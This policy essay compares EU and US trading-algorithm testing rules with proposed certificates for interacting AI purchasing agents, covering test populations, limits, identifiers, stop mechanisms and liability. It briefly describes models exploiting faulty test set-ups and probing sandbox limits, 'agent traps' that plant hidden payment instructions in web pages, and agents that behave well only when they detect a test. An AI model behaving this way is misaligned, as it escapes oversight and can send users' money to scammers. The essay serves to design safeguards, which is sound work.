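European law requires trading firms to test outside their live systems, and these cases show how much depends on that separation working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new safeguard resembling a pre-trade control, a classifier that looks for an agent probing the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the agent's action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own test environment. It did find several faulty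 set-ups that models had made use of, none of which compromised an outside system.

Testing an AI agent without internet access is safer but less informative, because an agent that will buy from real websites can't be tested on them. Trading firms address this problem with a small live trial, which they can limit to a hundred shares. Small live trials are harder to arrange for AI agents, because the harm from a malicious package on a public server can't be limited in the same way.

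### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments used groups built from a single model. The vending arena is an exception, but it has only a few competitors. Testing every mixture would quickly become impractical. Ten models can form 120 groups of three and, if a model can appear more than once, 2,002 groups of five. At six runs per group, testing the groups of five would take about 12,000 runs, and varying the agents' instructions or the order in which they act would take more.

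The tests are also short. An Andon Labs slide reproduced by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) puts both versions of Vending-Bench at about 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks listed at 175 or fewer. Language models adapt much faster than simple pricing programs, but a test of a few dozen turns still gives them little time to learn one another's habits.

Finally, these tests usually use imaginary money. In an exception, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents run real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, by spending little and selling nothing. But the agents had little reason to deal with each other, since their businesses sold things as different as funeral programmes and greetings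 from Santa.

Hammond and colleagues called for studies of how well such tests match real deployments. Researchers who simulate share trading can compare their results with decades of market data, but few such records exist for markets in which most buyers and sellers are AI agents.

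## What a certificate for interacting AI agents could require

Without such records, nobody can certify that an AI agent will behave well with unfamiliar agents. But a certificate can still state which system was tested, which other agents took part, what happened, and what will limit the damage if the tests missed something. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, likewise want certificates to contain only claims that testers can feasibly check. They doubt that anyone can yet usefully estimate how likely an agent is to ever break a safety rule.

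The trading rules provide an example to follow or a problem to avoid for each part of a certificate for interacting AI agents. In the table, RTS 6 refers to the EU's rules for trading firms, and RTS 7 refers to its rules for trading venues.

| Item | Closest trading rule | Adopt, change or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| System: model, tools, instructions and permissions | ESMA's definition of an algorithm | Change: include everything that shapes the agent's actions |
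| Stated use | RTS 6's duty to adapt tests to each market | Adopt |
| Population in the test | RTS 7's declaration, which gives the means of testing but not the result | Avoid: name the other agents and report the results |
| Hostile and faulty partners | Exchanges' conformance tests, which include lost connections | Change: add partners that cheat |
| Limits outside the agent | Hard blocks under RTS 6 and the US market access rule | Adopt |
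| Staged exposure | RTS 6's limits on a first deployment | Change: state what must happen before the limits rise |
| Identifier | India's exchange-issued code for each algorithm | Change: add the owner and the running copy |
| Stop with a safe state | RTS 6's kill switch and orderly shutdown | Change: write down what the agent leaves behind |
| Material change | ESMA's 2026 examples | Change: count changes in the other agents too |
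| Named signatory | The yearly certificate signed by a US broker's chief executive | Change: attach the results and a list of what nobody tested |
| Expiry date | European certificates that last until the firm changes its own algorithm | Avoid: set a date |

### The system and the company it keeps

The pricing experiments showed that a single sentence in an agent's instructions can change the prices it charges, so certifying the model alone isn't enough. Chan and colleagues would attach each certificate to an *instance*, one running copy of an agent with its own user, tools and memory, because two copies can behave differently. But a developer with 10,000 customers can't test each instance. A practical compromise is to test one version, state which settings users may change, and give each running copy its own identifier.

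Someone who deals with an agent must also be able to check that the certificate belongs to the copy they are dealing with. Chan and colleagues leave this as an open question. The check matters because a copy may not be running the certified code, just as Knight Capital's eighth server was running old code.

The certificate should then list the other agents in the test by model, number and instructions, including how many were copies of the agent itself. The FCA received 67 responses when it consulted on testing AI in live use. A few respondents said validation will have to cover interactions between models, because firms test a model in a single setting and then chain it together with others (FCA, *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing*, 2025). These are respondents' views and not FCA policy.

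The FIX working group that standardised certificates for trading algorithms will model agent workflows and consider how to govern and test them, Mondo Visione reports. The group will also look at sending FIX messages over MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. FIX's certificate format would be more useful for agents if it required the list of other participants.

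That list should include hostile and faulty partners. An exchange knows its members, but an agent on an open marketplace may deal with anyone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) of "agent traps", web pages or other material designed to hijack an agent, for instance with a hidden instruction to send money to a scammer. Faulty partners can be nearly as troublesome if they confirm an order late, send an invoice twice or forget what they agreed. Chan and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be better at manipulating weaker ones, so some of the hostile partners should be at least as capable as the agent under test.

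### Limits, stages and stops

An agent's limits have to be enforced by something it can't alter, which for a purchasing agent could be the payment service. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA's board on AI in retail finance, recommends requiring agents to carry verifiable mandates that set out their scope, limits and how to revoke them. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind the codes that identify companies in financial transactions, proposes a similar credential that an agent could present to prove its identity and authority. Such mandates and credentials would help a seller decide whether an agent may place an order, but they would not show how it behaves when a hundred similar agents want the same goods.

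The FCA's AI Live Testing, which began in October 2025, is the nearest official scheme to staged exposure. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, describes it as a space where firms test AI services in real-world conditions. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, help them with evaluation, live monitoring and risk management. According to the FCA (2026), eight more firms, including Barclays and UBS, started in April 2026, and the uses under test include payments made by agents. An evaluation is due in early 2027. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, already gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from the scheme.

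AI Live Testing should produce good evidence about how individual systems perform with real customers. But each firm tests its own application, so the scheme is unlikely to reveal much about how different firms' agents affect one another.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes pilots in which regulators, firms and researchers would run a small economy of agents under supervision, such as one that manages a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. This could avoid a weakness of small live trials of trading algorithms, where low limits keep any feedback loop too weak to notice. On a campus grid, the agents could respond to each other at full strength while any damage stayed on campus, though the results might not hold for a national grid.

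Stopping an agent is harder if it has passed part of its task to others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a stop should reach those delegated tasks too, with a safe way to resume if it proves unnecessary. For whole markets of agents, the paper proposes circuit breakers that work in steps, from raising fees or limiting request rates for particular fast-moving agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Starting with the milder steps makes sense because a full halt can remove prices or partners that others rely on, as the pause in sterling futures may have done in 2016. The hard part is setting the thresholds for each step, and the paper doesn't propose any.

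Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, much as the American exchanges cancelled trades after the 2010 crash. A marketplace can refund a payment, but it can't undo a disclosure, such as an agent sending a customer list to a competitor. Easy refunds might give developers less reason to prevent mistakes.

### Whose agent is it?

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, much as a registration number identifies a single aircraft rather than its model. The case for identifiers is strongest when an agent makes payments or contacts people. *Distributional AGI Safety* would let an agent into a market, including one created by another agent, only if its identifier is tied to a verified legal owner. *IDs for AI Systems* is more cautious, because attackers could use identifiers to choose their victims. It suggests that an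 intermediary could hold the owner's name and disclose it only when necessary.

Knowing which agents share a model or a vendor is just as important for interaction failures. A marketplace that issued the codes itself, as Indian exchanges do, could count how many agents have the same model or vendor.

Official work has mostly dealt with identity and permissions. Mills reports that Britain has no definition of agent identity, no requirement to verify it, and no register of companies that operate agents. Industry is developing one set of standards for payments and another for corporate identity, and the two don't work together. In the United States, a cybersecurity centre at the standards agency NIST took comments until April 2026 on how to authenticate agents and control what they may do. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence what regulators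 and buyers expect. Such standards would cover the identifier and permissions on a certificate, but not the test population.

### A certificate for a purchasing agent

Suppose a developer sells an agent that buys office supplies on an online marketplace. All the numbers in this certificate are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2: one fixed model; tools for search, messages and payment; no permission to open accounts or accept subscriptions |
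| Stated use | Office supplies for one company on one marketplace |
| Population in the test | 500 simulated sessions with 20 buyers and 60 sellers, built on five models |
| Result | Price paid above the cheapest suitable offer: 2% with 1 copy of the agent among the buyers, 3% with 5 copies, 14% with 10 |
| Hostile and faulty partners | 600 sessions with sellers that hid instructions in product pages, confirmed late or invoiced twice; no unauthorised payments |
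| Limits outside the agent | Payment service blocks orders above $500 and totals above $2,000 a week; marketplace blocks more than 60 messages an hour |
| Staged exposure | $50 an order for two weeks, $200 for four weeks, then $500; each increase requires no unauthorised orders |
| Identifier | Codes for the version, the running copy and the owner, issued by the marketplace |
| Stop with a safe state | Owner, marketplace or payment service can stop it; no new offers or payments, open offers withdrawn, and a list of unpaid and undelivered orders sent to a named person within five minutes |
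| Material change | New model, tool or permission; more than 5 changed decisions in 100 fixed scenarios; copies exceed a quarter of buyers |
| Signatories | The developer's head of testing and the customer's head of purchasing |
| Expiry date | Six months after the test |

The price result is the one an isolated test would miss. With ten copies in the market, half the buyers compete for the same cheap offers, and the sellers' agents respond by raising prices. The certificate therefore covers the agent only while its copies make up no more than a quarter of the buyers. The marketplace, unlike the developer, can monitor that share.

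The 600 hostile sessions produced no unauthorised payments, but that result can't confidently rule out a failure rate of one in 200. If the sessions are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.5 percent. If 10,000 copies each met one hostile seller a month, that rate would mean about 50 unauthorised payments a month, or at most $25,000 at $500 each.

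But an attacker won't use only the tricks in the test. Someone who found a trick that always worked could take $2,000 from every copy in a week, or $20 million in total. To prevent this, the payment service would also need to limit what all the copies together can pay a new seller.

The staged trial has a similar weakness if each customer runs it separately. A company that places ten orders a week will place 20 in the first stage. If a fault affects one order in 100, the company has only an 18 percent chance of seeing it. If 50 such companies pool their results, they will have 1,000 orders and will almost certainly see it.

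The 100 fixed scenarios are meant to catch gradual change, so the developer should compare each week's decisions with those of the tested version. But nearly all respondents to the FCA noted that AI systems can give different answers to identical inputs. The developer would first have to run the tested version several times to see how many decisions change by chance, and might then have to raise the threshold of five.

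### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

A certificate is easier to enforce for a purchasing agent on a marketplace, because the marketplace can refuse entry to an agent without one, as an exchange can refuse an algorithm. But the same agent could e-mail a supplier directly and pay by bank transfer. *Virtual Agent Economies* makes the related point that no single actor controls how separate an agent economy is from the human one, because that depends on everybody's choices.

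Payment networks could do some of an exchange's job, since many purchases pass through them, and Mills reports that Mastercard and Visa are already piloting payments by agents. Chan and colleagues propose that online services give agents a separate entrance. A service could attract agents with simpler pages and faster access there, then close the entrance in an emergency without shutting out people. They warn that services may have to do this soon, because agents that can use ordinary websites well will have less reason to use a special one.

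Trading rules also rely on a few units, such as the number of shares and the value of an order, that measure most of the harm an order can do. An agent's actions have no such units. An agent could commit its employer to a three-year contract by spending $20 on the first month, or reveal the employer's budget to a seller without spending anything. A certificate therefore needs separate limits for money, messages, data and commitments. The safest limit is often to withhold a permission altogether, which is why the example agent can't accept subscriptions.

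Language is also harder to check than numbers. If an agent writes "we'll take 40 if you can hold that price until March", a filter has to work out whether this is an offer, a question or a binding promise. Another model could judge the message, but hostile sellers could try to fool that model too. A simpler solution is to let agents negotiate in words but treat nothing as binding until both sides complete a form with the item, quantity, price and delivery date. The payment service can then check those fields as a broker checks an order. But the form wouldn't stop an agent from revealing a secret during the negotiation.

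Finally, the underlying models change often. Respondents told the FCA that vendors continuously update large models inside their products and that users can't see these updates. If a model changes every eight weeks and retesting takes three, the agent will lack a valid certificate for three weeks in every eight unless the old version stays in use. A trading firm can keep its old algorithm running while it tests the new one, but a company that rents a model can do so only if the provider keeps the old version available.

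### Should anyone certify agents at all?

The case against certification starts with TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites. According to Chan and colleagues, it often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Presumably, the sites with the most to gain from looking respectable were the most likely to seek one.

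Making certificates compulsory in a marketplace would remove much of that selection, since honest and dishonest developers would both need one. It wouldn't improve the checks, but the marketplace could do that by rerunning a random sample of the tests itself and revoking a certificate if the results differ. Showing buyers a table of results instead of a seal would also make them harder to mislead.

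Box-ticking would be harder to prevent, as the European declarations and Knight's certificate suggest. A named signatory helps only if that person can understand the results and delay the launch, and even then they may give in to commercial pressure.

Cost is another serious objection, which respondents to the FCA raised about validating AI models in general. If the 1,100 sessions in the example cost $15 each, one round of tests costs $16,500. Two renewals and two material changes a year would require four rounds, or $66,000. That is $660 per customer for a developer with 100 customers, and 66 cents for one with 100,000. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues add that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so careless competitors may win its customers. They hope that certified agents could charge more, but admit that the problem is hard.

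A marketplace could reduce the burden by maintaining one simulated market for all developers, as European exchanges must offer a test environment. It could also exempt agents that only search. Exempting agents that spend little is riskier, because thousands of copies can each stay below the threshold, as they can under India's limit of ten orders a second. The marketplace should add up the spending of all the copies before deciding whether the developer is exempt.

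#### Limits and monitoring instead

The alternative is to let agents in and control what they do. A spending limit works whatever the cause of the failure, and it applies to the system that is running, even one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Sometimes the other party can also check the result, for example by running an agent's code before paying for it.

The FCA may be heading this way. Mills recommends that it build the capacity to assess AI models "without becoming a certification function" and use AI to monitor outcomes across firms in near real time. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (2026) reports that at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, before any regulator had written rules aimed at the practice.

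The accidents at Knight and Citigroup support putting limits first, but someone still has to choose those limits. Ten thousand purchasing agents, each within its $500 limit, could spend $5 million on the same product in a minute. An interaction test can help the marketplace estimate, at least roughly, how many copies it can admit before their combined spending becomes a problem. Monitoring can show the rush only once it has begun, which may be too late if the agents act within seconds.

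So a sensible marketplace would require every agent that can pay or make commitments to have externally imposed limits, an identifier and a working stop mechanism. It would require interaction tests only for agents with many copies or large budgets. It would use the test results to help set the limits, but passing would not be a reason to relax them.

#### Making the owner pay

Liability could replace both approval and detailed limits. If owners have to pay for the harm their agents cause, they have a reason to test the agents, and regulators don't have to decide how the testing is done. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests a version in which an agent deposits a bond before taking on high-stakes work and forfeits it for malicious or negligent behaviour.

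This works best when one agent has clearly done something wrong. In an interaction failure, a thousand agents may each make a reasonable purchase and together empty the market. A court would struggle to find the negligent one, and each owner's share of the harm might be too small to pursue. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company. That could suit agents that one business runs, but it fits badly when the agents belong to strangers who never agreed to coordinate.

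Uncertainty about liability is also a problem in itself. Mills expects that a financial firm that can't tell who would bear a loss will ask the customer to confirm every step, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. Insurance could help, but before setting a premium, an insurer would want to know which version it was covering, what the agent could spend, how it had behaved among other agents and who could stop it. The developer would therefore still have to provide most of the information in the certificate.
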